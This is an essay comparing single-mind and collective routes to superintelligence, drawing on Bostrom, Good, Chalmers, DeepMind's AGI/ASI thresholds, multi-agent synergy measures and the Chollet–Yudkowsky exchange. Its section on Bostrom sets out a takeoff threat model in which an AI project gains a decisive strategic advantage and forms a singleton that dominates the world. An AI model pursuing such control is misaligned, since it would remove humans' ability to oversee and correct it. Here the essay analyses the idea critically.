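# Superintelligence and collective intelligence: what interaction among AI agents shows

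## What superintelligence and collective intelligence mean

Superintelligence is a possible future machine intelligence that would far exceed human cognitive performance in almost all domains. Collective intelligence is a group's ability to achieve what its best member could not achieve alone. The term "superintelligence" comes from philosophy and speculation about AI, while "collective intelligence" comes from psychology and the study of organisations. The two subjects now overlap because developers run AI models in groups as well as individually.

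Writers on superintelligence disagree about what would produce it. Many think it would come from a single machine that improves until no person or institution can keep up with it. Others hold that intelligence is social, and that even a brilliant individual owes most of that brilliance to other people, their institutions and their culture. Still others expect superintelligence to consist of many agents, none of them superintelligent alone. Much of this disagreement is about facts, but some of it arises because people use different definitions of a single mind and of how capable a system must be to qualify as superintelligent.

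### Agents and groups of agents

An AI agent is an AI model run in a loop. The model chooses an action, uses a tool such as a web search, receives the result, and repeats this until it finishes the task. A multi-agent system is two or more agents that exchange messages or act in a shared environment.

Suppose a school asks three agents which day next week suits its outdoor sports day. One agent, the orchestrator, divides the task between the other two and combines their results. It has one check the forecast, and that agent reports that Tuesday and Thursday should stay dry. It has the other search the school calendar, and that agent finds exams on Tuesday. The orchestrator combines the two reports and answers "Thursday".

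Three agents could also be organised in other ways. Each could work on the whole question, and a simple program could then return the most common answer. Or each could read the others' answers and revise its own, which researchers call debate. A single agent could also have looked up both the forecast and the calendar, so it takes some care to say what a group has added.

In all these arrangements a designer decides who talks to whom. *Superminds Test* (Li, Li et al., 2026) contrasts such systems with open "agent societies" like Moltbook, a social network where over two million agents post and reply as they choose.

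### Bostrom's three forms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the standard vocabulary in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which separates three forms. Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, quote the definitions:

- A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster".
- A collective superintelligence is made up of many lesser intellects. Together, over a wide range of general fields, they perform far better than "any current cognitive system".
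- A quality superintelligence is "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter".

Speed superintelligence is the easiest form to picture. Biological neurons peak at about 200 cycles a second, while a modern processor runs at about two billion, ten million times as fast. To a mind that made full use of this speed, the outside world would seem very slow. A quality superintelligence could do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot, much as humans do things that other animals cannot. A collective superintelligence does best on tasks that split into parts, and adding members or organising them better can improve it.

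Bostrom says that the forms of superintelligence differ in their "direct reach", the tasks each is good at, but have the same "indirect reach", because any of them could eventually produce the others. If he is right, which form arrives first matters a good deal just after it arrives, but less for what is eventually possible.

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, gives reasons to doubt that collective superintelligence deserves its own category. A collective needs a task that splits into parallel pieces, its members must spend effort communicating, and it cannot finish any one piece as quickly as a fast mind could. Someone who thinks ten times faster finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side find it only a little sooner than one person would. A comparable speed intelligence should therefore be at least as good as a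 collective at any task the collective can do. The guide adds that although a group's members bring different knowledge and approaches, a single fast system could try varied approaches one after another. The argument seems sound, but it assumes that somebody can build the fast system, whereas adding copies of a slow one requires only more hardware.

Bostrom compares speed and quality superintelligence with one human mind, but he compares collective superintelligence with every cognitive system that now exists, including companies and whole scientific fields. Present-day corporations are good examples of collective intelligence, as AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* explains, but they don't qualify as collective superintelligence because Bostrom reserves that term for systems much more powerful than today's human groups. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a critique of the assumptions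 behind talk of general AI, points out that Bostrom also compares machines with the combined intellectual capability of all humanity. By contrast, psychometrics, the measurement of human mental abilities, mostly measures individuals.

### One person or a research field

In June 2026, the AI laboratory Google DeepMind published *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026; revised in November), which gives a more exact pair of thresholds. The paper uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for a system roughly as intelligent as one person, meaning the median human on most cognitive tasks. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, because current models already surpass people in many respects.

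Their bar for artificial superintelligence (ASI) is far higher. An ASI must outperform large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. As an example, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years on a single problem with the technology and knowledge of 2010. With 20,000 experts, that is 200,000 years of work. The ASI must beat the best result the group could achieve, whether through one outstanding member or a team of the ideal size. AlphaGo falls well short because it is superhuman only at the board game Go. A system at expert level on all tasks would be somewhere between AGI and ASI.

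The 2010 cut-off keeps the human standard fixed. Without it, the standard would keep rising as better tools made people more capable, and the experts could spend their ten years building an ASI and then give it the problem.

An AGI matches one person, while an ASI outperforms a group the size of a research field, so picturing ASI as an extremely clever individual is misleading. An ASI may also be a group itself, since Genewein and colleagues allow a single ASI to consist of millions of instances, which are copies of a model that run at the same time. They set the bar high partly to avoid having to draw an exact line between individuals and collectives.

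The line between a single superintelligence and a collective of AI agents would be hard to draw. Digital copies can share their memories in full, and identical copies can even pool the raw adjustments by which they learn, which no group of human colleagues can do. It is therefore unclear whether a million such copies would be one mind or a million. Whether they would also form a "group agent", an organised group with beliefs and goals of its own, is a separate question. Two people who both predict "ASI" can therefore be describing different futures, one with a single, immensely capable mind and the other with a vast organisation of modest ones.

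### A score for any agent

Genewein and colleagues tie their thresholds loosely to a formal measure that two of them, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, had proposed long before. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) reviewed psychologists' definitions of intelligence and found that practically all of them treat it as a property of an individual who interacts with an environment. In their summary, intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

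An environment here is anything that receives actions and sends back observations and a reward. Legg and Hutter give the example of a game in which the environment tosses two 50-cent coins and the agent guesses the number of heads. If the guess is correct, the agent wins both coins. With fair coins, the chance of one head is a half, and the chances of no heads and two heads are a quarter each, so the agent does best by guessing "one" every round, which wins 50 cents a round on average. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent will notice after a while and change its guess.

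The Legg-Hutter score extends this to every environment that a computer could simulate. It is the average reward an agent can expect across all of them, with simpler environments given more weight. The weights cannot be equal because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, and each extra bit halves the weight. They justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. For example, almost everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although there is a polynomial that fits those four numbers and continues with 58. Legg and Hutter want agents to earn credit, on average, for making the simpler guess.

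That step is open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the link between intelligence and good decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Nobody can compute the score, even in principle. Genewein and colleagues use the score as a guide to the idea of a continuum and acknowledge the objection that average performance over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for systems that have to be useful in the actual world.

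Legg and Hutter's measure can apply to groups as well as individuals because it places no restriction on what an agent contains. An agent is any rule that chooses the next action based on the history so far, and Legg and Hutter count a human pushing buttons on a keyboard as one. A company or a million instances of a model could also be an agent, provided that the whole group takes in one stream of observations and produces one stream of actions. The score doesn't depend on how much computation an agent uses, so a group that decides slightly better than a lone agent scores higher even if it uses a thousand times as much computation.

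### Three ways to say that a group did better

The natural test of collective intelligence compares a group with its own members. Li and colleagues state it as an inequality in which the group's result must exceed the highest result that any member achieves alone. They add that the group must do this without a hierarchy or protocol fixed in advance, which would rule out any team with an orchestrator. The term is more useful without that condition, since companies have hierarchies and are a common example of collective intelligence. The definition rightly excludes agents that are merely numerous, such as a thousand that never read each other's output.

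Organisational psychologists use a pair of neighbouring terms, which Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, apply to AI. A team shows "strong synergy" if it matches or exceeds its best member, and "weak synergy" if it exceeds the average of its members. (A tie with the best member is therefore strong synergy but not collective intelligence.) They express a shortfall as a fraction:

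relative synergy gap = (best member's score − team's score) / best member's score

Outperforming its average member is a low bar for a team, because the team only has to listen to its better members some of the time. It may still do worse than those members would have done without the others.

Another comparison is between a team and one agent given the same total computation. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) points out in *PACE* that a team that talks for several rounds makes many model calls where a lone agent makes one, and that a lone agent also improves if it can think for longer or try several times and take the most common answer. Three agents that debate for two rounds, for example, make six calls, and in the second round each agent must also read what the other two wrote. If questions and answers are equally long, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's formula implies that the debate uses as much computation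 as nine separate tries by one agent, so the fair comparison is with a vote over nine tries.

Whether debate among agents appears to help can depend on what it is compared with. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi discusses experiments by Choi and colleagues across 14 combinations of model and benchmark. A single run averaged 67.0% correct and a debate among five agents averaged 71.5%, an apparent gain of about 4.5 percentage points. But a simple vote over the five agents' first answers, before any of them had read another's, averaged 74.7%. The extra attempts more than account for the gain, and the debate that followed lowered accuracy by about three points.

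"The same computation" can mean equal thinking, total text, money, elapsed time, number of tries or tool use, and a comparison can rarely match all of these at once. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi therefore sets a different requirement for each conclusion. To show that a team gains from coordination, the comparison needs a lone agent that uses at least as much of the chosen resources as the team. A lone agent that uses no more than the team is enough to show that the team does not gain.

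The example below uses invented scores out of 100 to show the differences. The first team has three different models, which score 50, 60 and 70 alone. The second team has three copies of one model, which score 59, 60 and 61 alone.

| Team | Average member | Best member | One agent with the team's computation | Team's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models | 60 | 70 | 64 (the middling model) | 66 |
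| Three copies of one model | 60 | 61 | 68 | 65 |

The mixed team beats its average member, and it beats the middling model even when that model has the whole budget. But it does worse than its best member alone, with a relative synergy gap of 4/70, or about 6%, so it is not collectively intelligent. The team of copies does beat its best member, but one copy with the whole budget would have done better. Comparing a team with a single agent given equal computation can therefore be an easier or a harder test than comparing it with its best member, depending on which agent gets the budget. The test is hardest when the best member gets the whole budget.

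Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, ran such a test on questions that require several linked steps. When both were allowed the same amount of thinking, single agents matched or beat the teams. A team that fails such a test uses computation inefficiently, but it could in principle still be superintelligent, because Bostrom's and DeepMind's definitions concern performance and not the computation it requires. Giving a single agent more computation does not always fix its failures, either. Tran and Kiela's theory predicts that teams become competitive when a single agent makes poor use of the material it is given.

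## The case that the growth of a single mind is what matters

The best-known arguments for superintelligence start from one machine that is cleverer than one person. I. J. Good, David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom each gave a version in which the machine's lead grows because designing machines takes intelligence. None of them was arguing against collective intelligence, but their arguments refer to individuals at particular steps. Replacing those individuals with a population of AI systems shows which steps need a single mind.

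### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The statistician I. J. Good gave the argument in a few sentences. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Step by step, the argument is:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so the machine will be better at it than any person.
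3. The machine can therefore design something better than the best machine people can design. Since people designed it, it can design a machine better than itself.
4. The better machine can do the same, and so can each of its successors.
5. There will therefore be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.

Step 1 compares one machine with one person, and step 2 treats design as something one person does. Nobody designs a modern AI model alone, so a machine could beat every individual designer and still be worse at design than the organisation that built it. Suppose that a laboratory of 1,000 researchers builds a machine that does the work of ten of them. The laboratory now has the equivalent of 1,010 researchers, which is a useful gain but too small to count as an intelligence explosion. It could run 1,000 copies of the machine and, if the copies' work adds up,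 gain the equivalent of 10,000 researchers, but then the argument depends on the number of copies as well as on the machine's ability. A defender of Good could reply that the machine might have ideas that all 1,000 researchers together would never have, which may be true but is an extra premise.

The argument can also be restated for groups. A population of AI systems is ultraintelligent if together they far surpass any human organisation at every intellectual activity. Designing AI is one of those activities, so the population could design a better population, and so on. This version is also valid, and its third step is sounder than the original because it compares the population with the kind of organisation that designs AI. However, its first step is more demanding. Outperforming a large organisation is close to the bar that Genewein and colleagues set for ASI, so the restated argument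 starts near the level of capability that Good's argument was meant to reach.

Good did not insist on one machine. In an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he expected machines to communicate so well that they could act as one, unlike human committees, which rely on slow speech. With tight enough links, it would be "a matter of definition whether we had one machine or several". He imagined an American and a Russian machine meeting at a summit conference, possibly by satellite, and deciding to connect themselves into a single machine. He wanted there to be only one in the end, under United Nations control, because separate machines might come into conflict. In a note to the essay, he also considered whether a brain with too many neurons might become "mentally unbalanced", just as companies and countries can be too large. He preferred other explanations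 of why people are not cleverer, but it is fair to worry that a big enough mind might have the organisational problems of a group.

### Chalmers's proportionality thesis

The philosopher David Chalmers turned Good's few sentences into a formal argument. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The premises are:

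1. There will be AI within centuries.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ within decades.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ within decades.

It follows that there will be AI++. Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", that is, unless something stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create others. A nuclear war or a decision not to continue would be a defeater.

Chalmers supports the first premise by pointing out that evolution produced human intelligence without forethought, and that people should eventually be able to simulate a brain. The second relies on the fact that engineers can usually improve a method once it works. The third depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, which is that an increase in a system's intelligence brings a proportionate increase in its ability to design intelligent systems.

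If the thesis holds, small gains are enough. When each generation is 10% more intelligent than its creator, intelligence increases a hundredfold in 49 generations. But if returns diminish, so that a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then 2.5% and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%. Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, but he finds the thesis plausible because modest differences between designers can produce large differences between their designs. For example, Alan Turing could design a computer, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance.

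The thesis is not true of every skill. In a later reply to critics, Chalmers recalls a teacher in a Berkeley audience who parodied it by proposing a "teaching explosion", in which a superteacher could teach even better teachers, who could teach better ones still. Nobody expects this to happen. A teacher who is 10% better does not reliably produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and the limits of human brains would eventually stop the process. AI design may be different because a designer can change the machine's capacity itself, but this still needs to be shown.

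Chalmers refers to individuals in his definitions, which compare a machine with single humans, and in the proportionality thesis, where one system designs the next. But each generation builds a successor, so the gains don't have to return to the same mind. The argument works the same way if the thesis is instead that a group of AI systems with 10% more ability at AI research can create a group at least 10% better than the one its predecessor could create. Chalmers also offers a version of the argument that doesn't rely on intelligence. It requires only some capacity, such as programming ability, that grows along with the ability to create systems that have more of it, and that brings with it other abilities people care about. A group can also have such a capacity.

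The logic applies to populations better than the evidence does. Turing's example is about the quality of one mind, and ten average people would probably not have designed a computer either. The example still supports the thesis if a population improves because its members become more intelligent, but if the population only gets larger, the thesis needs separate evidence that research increases in proportion to the number of researchers.

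A population also changes what could stop the process. Chalmers notes that when an AI+ tries to create something greater, other AI+ systems may already exist and be able to block it. But a large population could also make a successor more likely, since only one member has to try to create one, provided that the others cannot stop it.

In his reply to critics, Chalmers argues that greater speed and numbers alone might bring something very close to AI++, even if machines could not have much better algorithms than humans. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. Such a being would stand to people at least as people stand to dogs, if not as they stand to mice.

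### Bostrom's route from a fast takeoff to world control

Chalmers allows decades for each step and leaves open who would control the result. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* argues for a faster process with a single winner. A "takeoff", in this book, is the passage from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence, and its speed depends on two quantities:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

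Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. Doubling the effort doubles the rate, and so does halving the resistance. Bostrom admits that the formula is only qualitative until someone says how to measure its terms, which economists' growth equations try to do. The full argument has seven steps:

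1. A machine reaches the level of one adult who has ordinary tools and information.
2. Recalcitrance is then low, because programmers can edit software, buy more hardware and give the system more to read.
3. Optimisation power rises as success attracts money and people. After a point that Bostrom calls the crossover, it rises further because the system does most of the work of improving itself.
4. The takeoff is therefore fast (days or less) or moderate (months or years).
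5. A takeoff this quick leaves the leading project far ahead of its rivals.
6. The lead gives the project a decisive strategic advantage, which means enough technological and other superiority to dominate the world completely.
7. It will probably use that advantage to form a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top.

The faster the takeoff, the further ahead a given head start puts the leader. A rival that starts six months behind stays fairly close throughout a takeoff that lasts ten years. If the takeoff lasts a week, the leader finishes about 25 weeks before the rival begins. In Bostrom's examples of past projects, as summarised in *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), the leader was typically between a few months and a few years ahead.

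The claim of low recalcitrance is weaker than it looked in 2014. Bostrom suggested that a new human-level system could quickly learn a great deal by reading the internet. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to this chapter, one reader asked why such a system would not already have read most of it on the way to human level. Developers have since done roughly that, training language models on enormous amounts of internet text from the start. Another reader objected that unused hardware and content would give only one-off gains, so the argument for a fast takeoff must depend on a very large rise in optimisation power. The same reader noted that Bostrom gives no figures for this rise.

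The table restates the steps that refer to an individual.

| Step | The individual in it | With a population of AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Human level | One machine matches one adult | Holds, though the population might get there without any member that does |
| 2. Low recalcitrance | One system is easy to improve | Holds for software and hardware, but organisation may be harder to improve |
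| 3. Crossover | The system's gains return to itself | Holds if the population does most of the work of improving AI |
| 5 and 6. Decisive lead | One project is far ahead | Fails unless the population acts as a unit |
| 7. Singleton | One agency makes the highest decisions | Holds if common goals or rules bind the population |

Bostrom has a reason to expect trouble at step 2. People already put vast effort into making organisations more efficient, yet this may raise humanity's total capacity by no more than a couple of percent a year. Organisations also fit their circumstances less well as those circumstances change, so they need constant reform just to avoid getting worse. Bostrom concludes that better organisation could bring only a slow takeoff, because people run organisations at human speed. But a company of AI agents would not have that limit, although it might still need constant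 reform.

The larger difficulty is explaining how one agent would gain a decisive lead. KatjaGrace points out that all the copies of an AI could together be far more capable than the rest of humanity without giving any one agent an advantage, because different people and companies may control the copies. New technologies usually spread this way. In a guest contribution to the same guide, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that a small group with better technology normally sells or leases it, since it is worth more when more people use it. Christiano estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become something like 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. An abrupt jump of that size is conceivable, but he thinks it unlikely.

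A population could still hold the lead if its members worked toward the same goals. Copies of one model might do so because their developer gave them all the same goals, and their owner might keep them instead of selling access. The final step doesn't need a single mind either. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, counts a democratic world republic as a possible singleton, along with a dictatorship and a superintelligent machine. A singleton could also arise because all advanced cultures came to share the same basic values, and it may contain many kinds of agents with different aims. Bostrom's last steps require unity in decisions, which a brilliant machine would have but a million agents with different owners probably would not.

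### Whether numbers can replace quality

Someone could accept all these restatements and still think that the single mind decides the matter, because a better mind may be able to do things that no number of lesser minds can. A million mice could not prove a theorem, however well they cooperated. This is Bostrom's idea of a quality superintelligence, and if machines can be as far above people as people are above mice, then a large population of human-level agents will not do as a substitute. (How much of the human advantage over other animals comes from individual brains, and how much from culture, is itself in dispute.)

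If one attempt solves a problem with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, then *n* attempts solve it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a 1% chance per attempt, 300 attempts succeed about 95% of the time, provided that someone can recognise the right answer. But if *p* is zero, no number of attempts is enough. People who doubt that more minds can substitute for better ones think that human-level minds have no chance per attempt on many important problems. Their opponents can answer that members of a group can build on one another's partial results rather than just repeat attempts, so a problem that is impossible for each of them alone may be possible for the group.

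The history of science offers evidence for both sides. A participant in the discussion of *Superintelligence 5* observed that Europe had fewer than 200 million people in 1700 and still produced Newton, while today's far larger population of trained composers has not produced a thousand Mozarts. By this participant's count, significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. The participant blamed poor organisation, because scientists cannot read or even notice most of what others publish. Another reader, who had worked on graphene, thought the problem was increasing difficulty, since the early experiments on the material were simple enough for many people to do and each later one was much harder. This reader also doubted that science would keep up its present pace if it shrank to its size in the 1700s. Both explanations fit the decline, so the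 decline does not show that extra researchers add nothing, but it does suggest that doubling their number will not double the number of great discoveries.

A 1999 chess game compares one outstanding mind with a crowd more directly. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played White over the internet against "the World", a team that anybody could join. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part. Each side had 24 hours per move, and the World played whichever move received the most votes. Four teenage experts recommended moves, and the players debated them on public bulletin boards, which Kasparov could read. On its tenth turn the World played a new move suggested by one of the experts, 15-year-old Irina Krush, and the position became extremely complicated. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and said afterwards that no other game had taken him so much effort.

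For those who put quality first, the game shows that 50,000 people with far more total thinking time could not together play as well as Kasparov. Those who put groups first can say that almost everyone on the World's side would have lost quickly playing him alone, yet together they held out for months. The World clearly played far above the level of its average member. But its result against Kasparov doesn't show whether it was collectively intelligent, because he was not a member of the team. The right comparison would be with the World's strongest adviser playing alone with the same 24 hours for each move, which was never tried.

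Votes were also a crude way to combine what the players knew. Late in the game, Krush's recommendation did not reach the voters in time, and they chose a weaker move. Chess programs also helped with the analysis, so the contest was not only between humans. One game with so many complications is poor evidence for any general law, but it counts against the idea that enough people will automatically outdo an expert.

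### How fast single models have improved

Recent test results are the best empirical support for the view that the growth of a single system is what matters. Genewein and colleagues cite the International AI Safety Report, which found that scores on many benchmarks had risen faster in recent years and had nearly reached the maximum on many of them. They add that, over a limited range, researchers have predicted very well how much a model improves with more computation, although some of these simple trends have broken down.

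AI progress extends beyond tests to practical work. The recent examples that Genewein and colleagues list include AI systems rewriting a 500,000-line program in a different programming language in under two weeks. AI systems also found nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, confirmed them and drafted the repairs.

For Chalmers's thesis, the ability to do research matters more than benchmark scores, and that ability has grown too. In August 2026, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reported that Astra, an OpenAI model, had solved or substantially advanced ten long-standing problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science.

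A result published under one model's name may not be the work of one mind in Good's sense. The research group Epoch AI usually lets models run computer code before they answer questions on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, so the scores are those of an agent with tools. Google's Deep Think mode explores several lines of thought in parallel, and xAI's Grok 4 Heavy has several agents work on the same question and compare their results. One item on the list that Genewein and colleagues give is openly the work of several agents, which hold a tournament of hypotheses about new uses for existing drugs. To credit a result to a single line of reasoning, we therefore need to know how many attempts ran in parallel and how the system chose among them. Still, extra attempts alone are unlikely to explain the solution of long-standing mathematical problems. Earlier models probably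 had almost no chance of solving them on any one attempt, and repetition helps little when the chance is that low, so the models themselves must have become much better.

Better models do not show that a single mind improved them. Axios also reported that AI systems had begun to automate parts of AI research, while people still chose the goals, checked the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure. Genewein and colleagues attribute the growth of the past decade to better hardware, more spending on it and better algorithms. Each year, hardware gives about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar, spending on hardware grows about 2.5 times, and algorithms need about a third as much computation for the same result. Together, these multiply "effective compute" by roughly ten each year. The gains in algorithms came mostly from many small changes and included few breakthroughs. This looks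 more like the work of an industry than of Good's lone machine designer.

The same growth also allows larger populations of AI instances. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if it continued for ten years, effective compute would be ten billion times as large, enough to replace each AI instance that can run today with more instances than there are people. Developers can use the extra computation for a better model or for more copies of the current one, and so far they have done both.

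## The case that intelligence grows through societies

A rival tradition attributes the growth of intelligence to interaction between minds. People can do far more today than they could 10,000 years ago, although their brains have hardly changed. Supporters credit larger societies, better institutions and accumulated knowledge, and they expect AI to develop in the same way. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, a short statement of this view published in *Science* in March 2026, three researchers at Google call the idea of a single mind improving itself to godlike intelligence "almost certainly wrong" (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026).

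### Earlier leaps in intelligence

Evans and colleagues argue from history. They describe several earlier "intelligence explosions", each of which they attribute to a new social unit and not to better individual brains:

1. Primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups, and not with the difficulty of the habitat.
2. Language let knowledge build up over generations, so nobody had to work out the whole of it again. The psychologist Michael Tomasello calls this the "cultural ratchet".
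3. Writing, law and bureaucracy turned social intelligence into institutions, which can coordinate work over longer periods than any of their members could.

Their example of the third is a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what the accounts did for the economy. They say the accounting system was in practice more intelligent than the scribe.

They conclude that the next leap will be social too, beginning with eight billion people interacting with hundreds of billions of AI agents, and eventually trillions. They also see signs of this in current AI. Developers train language models on what people have written for one another, so the models inherit the products of the ratchet. Experiments by Evans, Agüera y Arcas and others also suggest that reasoning models simulate a discussion among several perspectives.

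Evans and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" more broadly than Good, who applied it to machines that design better machines. For them, a new kind of organisation that makes a group much more capable is enough, which is why they can say that the explosion has already started.

### Three claims about social intelligence

The essay combines three claims that are easy to confuse:

- **Causal:** intelligence arises through social life. Evans and colleagues write that transformative intelligence has emerged from social organisation and will continue to do so.
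- **Constitutive:** intelligence is a property of groups. They call human intelligence "a collective property, not an individual one".
- **Methodological:** researchers should study groups. They want AI developers to learn from sociology and from research on teams.

Societies can cause intelligence to grow (the causal claim) even if intelligence does not consist of social interaction (the constitutive claim). For example, someone who learned arithmetic from a teacher can later do sums alone.

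A group can also have an ability without any history of social life among its members. An engineer could design a hundred simple programs that recognise faces together, although none of them can do it alone. The group would have this ability as soon as the engineer switched it on. If any exchange of signals counts as social life, then the causal claim is true of almost everything, including the neurons in a single brain.

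The methodological claim doesn't follow from either of the others. Even if all intelligence came from social life, testing one child or one chimpanzee at a time might be the best way to understand it. Someone who thinks intelligence belongs only to individuals could still have good reason to study groups of AI agents, because companies use agents in groups and groups can fail in ways their members do not.

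Forecasts of superintelligence depend mostly on the causal claim, especially on whether the next large gains will come from social organisation. The scribe is an example of the constitutive claim. Even if the grain accounts were more intelligent than the scribe, the next large gains in AI could still come from better individual models.

### Chollet's argument and Yudkowsky's reply

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning software Keras, made a related argument in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, published an answer by its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) quotes Chollet at length and responds point by point.

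Chollet's main claim is that the brain is not what limits a person's achievements. Children who grow up outside human society do not develop human intelligence, and people with extremely high IQs do not gain extreme power or solve the great outstanding problems. Chollet argues that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in books, computers, mathematics and institutions. He concludes that civilisation as a whole will create superhuman AI, and that a single such AI will be no more able to create its own successor than a single person is.

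Bostrom (2009) had taken almost the opposite position. In *Superintelligence*, a short essay that shares its title with his later book, he suggested that human brain power is arguably the main limit on how fast civilisation develops.

Yudkowsky accepts that children need society, but argues that the cases of isolated children don't show how much of human intelligence society supplies. The part of the brain that handles vision does not develop well without light, yet much of its structure is probably inherited. Evolution could let it depend on light because young animals nearly always have light. The brain could have come to depend on company in the same way, because children have nearly always had other people around them.

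As for people with high IQs, Yudkowsky points out that human brains are all very similar. Nobody has had a brain that was a hundred times the normal size or ran 10,000 times as fast. The fact that even the cleverest chimpanzee has never built a rocket doesn't show that no human could reach the Moon.

Yudkowsky's best counterexample to the argument about civilisation is Go. Human players built up their knowledge of the game over many generations, and even the most talented person could not rediscover all of it alone. In 2017, AlphaGo Zero surpassed that knowledge after three days of playing against itself, without learning from human games. So it is not a general rule that a single system cannot get much further than civilisation has. Chollet would need to explain why the rule holds for designing AI when it fails for Go.

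*Limits to Learning*, an essay that applies theories of cultural evolution to AI, argues that a program that plays itself at Go can produce as much data as it needs because the rules simulate the game perfectly. There is no such simulation of medicine or politics, where somebody has to try things and see what happens. This explanation is good for fields that depend on slow experiments. It is weaker for mathematics, where a computer can check a proof without data from the outside world and AI has made great progress. AI research is in between, because developers can test a new training method entirely on computers, but a large test is slow and expensive.

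Chollet also appeals to the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method does better than chance when averaged over all possible problems. On this basis, there is no such thing as general intelligence. Yudkowsky answers that the real world contains patterns, whereas most possible worlds do not. One simple way to learn from a pattern is Laplace's rule of succession. After *M* heads and *N* tails, it gives the probability that the next toss will be heads as:

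(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, for example, the answer is 151/227, or about two thirds. The rule adapts to a coin with any bias, so it is more general than a rule that always gives heads a 73% chance. A person is more general still, because a person would also notice a repeating sequence such as heads, tails, tails. None of this would help in a world without patterns, but nobody lives in one. (Legg and Hutter make a similar assumption when they give simple environments more weight.)

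The remaining disagreement is about bottlenecks. In the AI Podcast Clips interview *François Chollet*, Chollet accepts that a system can improve itself but says that improving one part makes another part the bottleneck. Yudkowsky also expects bottlenecks but thinks they would limit progress less. If AI researchers could think 1,000 times as fast and had computers but could not run new physical experiments, he would expect progress to speed up greatly, though perhaps only by a factor of 50.

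We can use a standard formula to compare these positions. If a fraction *f* of the work takes as long as before, and the rest goes *s* times as fast, the whole job goes 1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*s*) times as fast. For the whole job to go 50 times as fast when *s* is 1,000, *f* must be about 2%. If half of the work took as long as before, the whole job could never go more than twice as fast. Chollet's statement that brains were never a significant bottleneck in AI design implies that *f* is close to 1, which is hard to believe of work that consists largely of thinking and programming. But Yudkowsky's factor of 50 is only a guess.

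In a blog post about Chollet's essay, the computer scientist Boaz Barak took a middle position. He agreed that intelligence alone has rarely made individuals influential, citing the prodigy William James Sidis. But he argued that simulating a larger and faster population of average people would still accelerate science. A society can thus be the source of progress even if its members think much faster than people do.

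Yudkowsky could accept that, because he doesn't see what the word "individual" adds to Chollet's description of an intelligence explosion. He thinks it makes little practical difference whether a system is one agent or a hundred, as long as it pursues its goals coherently. His reply rebuts the claim of "impossibility" in Chollet's title. It doesn't show that an explosion will happen, and he says he isn't trying to make the whole case for one.

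### What made humans successful

Both sides appeal to the success of the human species. If that success came mainly from better brains, then artificial brains better than ours might open up a similar gap between machines and people. If it came mainly from culture, a brilliant machine on its own might achieve little.

Some of the evidence for the importance of culture comes from failed expeditions. *The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) describes John Franklin's 1845 expedition to find the Northwest Passage, which had two ships, a large library and food for three years. Ice trapped the ships at King William Island in the Arctic, and everyone died of starvation and scurvy, possibly made worse by lead from their tinned food. The Netsilik Inuit had lived there for almost a thousand years, and their name for the island's main harbour means "lots of fat". The sailors were presumably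 as intelligent as the Inuit, but in two years they did not work out how to live there. In 1903, the Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen came to the same island, learned from the Netsilik how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and survived.

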